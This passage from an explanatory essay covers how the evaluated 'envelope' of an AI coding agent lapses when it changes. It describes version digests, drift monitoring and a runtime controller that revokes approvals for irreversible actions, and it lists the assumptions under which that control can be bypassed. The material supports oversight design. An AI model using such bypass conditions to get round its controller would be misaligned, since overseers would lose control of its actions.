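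The makers don't always have to repeat every test. EU product guidance, which Schnurr summarises, allows them to skip tests of anything the modification didn't affect. For the repository agent, that might work out as follows:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | All success rates, and how reliably the agent asks or stops | Access limits that the code-hosting service enforces |
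| New harness or instructions | Success rates and tests of any limits in the harness | Access limits enforced elsewhere |
| New tool | Success on tasks where the agent might use it, and tests of what the agent can reach | Results with the tool switched off |
| Wider permissions | Claims about the worst the agent can do | Success on tasks that don't need the new access, probably |
| Weaker filters or less human review | The rate of harmful changes that get through | The success rate before review |
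| New users | The share of each type of request, and the share outside the envelope | Success on each type, if the types are narrow enough |

A company can recalculate the shares from its logs in an afternoon, but new success rates require new test runs. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model every few months during the period of its forecasting study, so an envelope tied to one model would not have stayed valid for long.

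### Tying a result to a version

The makers can list everything that defined the tested agent: the model version, harness release, instructions, tools and permission settings. Software can turn this list into a digest, a short code that changes if any item changes. The makers publish the digest with the results, and the harness computes it again at the start of every run. If the two codes differ, the run is outside the envelope. (The signed certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose has much the same purpose.)

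A digest can't reveal a change that the harness doesn't know about. A model's provider may serve it with different software under the same name, for example. The makers can look for hidden changes by rerunning a fixed set of tasks every month, but small drops are hard to see. If the agent normally solves 80% of 200 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference between two months of up to

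1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.078

or about 8 points. Narrowing that to 3 points takes nearly 1,400 runs each month, which would cost about $4,500 at the $3.26 per task quoted earlier. Using the same tasks each time helps, because their difficulty stays the same.

An envelope should probably also have an expiry date. OpenAI found that failure rates vary from week to week within one model's deployment, so the evidence for an envelope can go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed.

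### Approvals that lapse when the facts change

An approval can also expire within a single job. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the payment now needs senior review.

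Their design separates the approval, which is a recorded decision, from an "allowance", which is permission to carry it out:

1. When the agent proposes a payment, a controller checks the facts, the evidence, the rules in force and the authority of whoever approved it.
2. If everything is in order, the controller issues an allowance and records every item it relied on. This record is the read set.
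3. Every later event goes into a log. If an event changes an item in the read set, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again.
4. Just before the payment, the software that sends it asks the controller whether the allowance is still current.

If the controller decided at position *s* in the log and the payment is due at position *t*, the rule is

the allowance is valid at *t* only if no event between *s* and *t* changed an item in the read set

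A lapsed allowance does not resume automatically. If the estimate rose to $7,200 and then returned to $4,800, the controller would still have to make a new decision.

Bhadane and colleagues prove that every irreversible or externally binding action under the controller's authority has a current permission when it starts. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Every such action goes through the controller. An employee who edits the payment database directly gets around it.
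- Every relevant event reaches the log before any action that depends on it. If the new estimate sits in someone's inbox, the controller will allow the payment.
- Nobody alters old log entries, stored decisions or past versions of the rules.
- No event can enter the log between the final check and the action.

The read set must also be complete. If the controller relied on a fact without recording it, a change in that fact won't cancel anything. The guarantee covers only the moment when the action starts, so the facts may still change before a bank completes the payment.

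The researchers tested the design on 42 cases they had written themselves, with scripted proposals in place of a live agent. In 15 of the cases, an approval later became invalid. A comparison system that never rechecked its approvals let all 15 actions through. The new design stopped 14 and reversed the other, which had started before the facts changed. It also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, while the comparison system sent 5, and it needlessly held one of 15 harmless cases.

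Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison system was bound to lose. A simple check of the amount just before payment would have caught the $7,200 claim, but they didn't test their design against one. Their results show that the rules work as written but don't show how many bad payments a real insurer would avoid.

An envelope could lapse by the same rule, with the agent's configuration as its read set. The makers would have to decide which changes count. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, a version of the controller that treated every change as relevant made 74 new decisions and needlessly cancelled five allowances. The version with a list of relevant facts did neither. If an envelope lapsed every time a help file changed, people would soon ignore it. But a short list of relevant changes is safe only if it includes every change that matters.

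### Who is responsible outside the envelope

With a published envelope, the small company with the broken login could see that nobody had tested the agent with a password for a live database. Deployers also need this information to meet their own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out their duty to monitor a high-risk system based on its instructions, and to make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They can't do this properly if the instructions are vague.

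The makers can also use an envelope as an excuse. If it requires every bug request to include steps to reproduce the bug, most bug requests in SWE-chat fall outside it, and the makers could blame users for most failures even though they knew how people write requests. Tesla's manual excluded the kind of road where the Williston crash happened, but the NTSB still named the car's design as a contributing factor. The same reasoning seems right for an agent whose harness could easily detect that a condition has failed but lets the agent continue.

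Under the AI Act, providers have to describe the risks of foreseeable misuse, and the draft guidelines reject empty disclaimers. But a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant, Copilot, and a customer's employee does it anyway. The employee's company might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these rules a potential "massive time bomb".

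The July amendments help such a company by requiring the original provider to give it technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. But the provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider shouldn't have to support every experiment its customers try, but the exemption means it can know about a dangerous failure and have no duty under this article to warn the company most likely to encounter it.

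One way to tell a fair envelope from an excuse is to check what share of real requests fall inside it. If 90% do, the exclusions probably cover unusual uses. If 15% do, the makers have excluded the ordinary use of their product and should either improve the agent or stop advertising it for that work.

### Who can check

Measuring that share requires usage data, which developers and their customers mostly keep private. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess their own systems for nearly all the listed uses, and only biometric systems may need an independent body to take part. National authorities supervise the results. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans.

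A deployer can check its own logs, but they cover only one company's requests. The developer can see requests from more customers, though it may not be allowed to read the sessions of those that pay for privacy. Each customer could instead report only totals, which would reveal almost nothing about anyone's code. For example, a customer might report that it made 1,000 requests, that 620 were inside the envelope, and that 70 of those 620 failed.

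The totals depend on who decides which requests were inside the envelope. If the makers' own gate classifies the requests, the makers benefit whenever it labels a failure as outside. An auditor bound by confidentiality could relabel a random sample, and 200 requests would be enough to estimate the share inside to within about 7 percentage points. Auditors would need good records, and somebody would have to pay them. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a workshop of over 40 experts, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) list what agents should log and how to divide liability as open research questions. They also doubt that grants alone can sustain independent evaluators.
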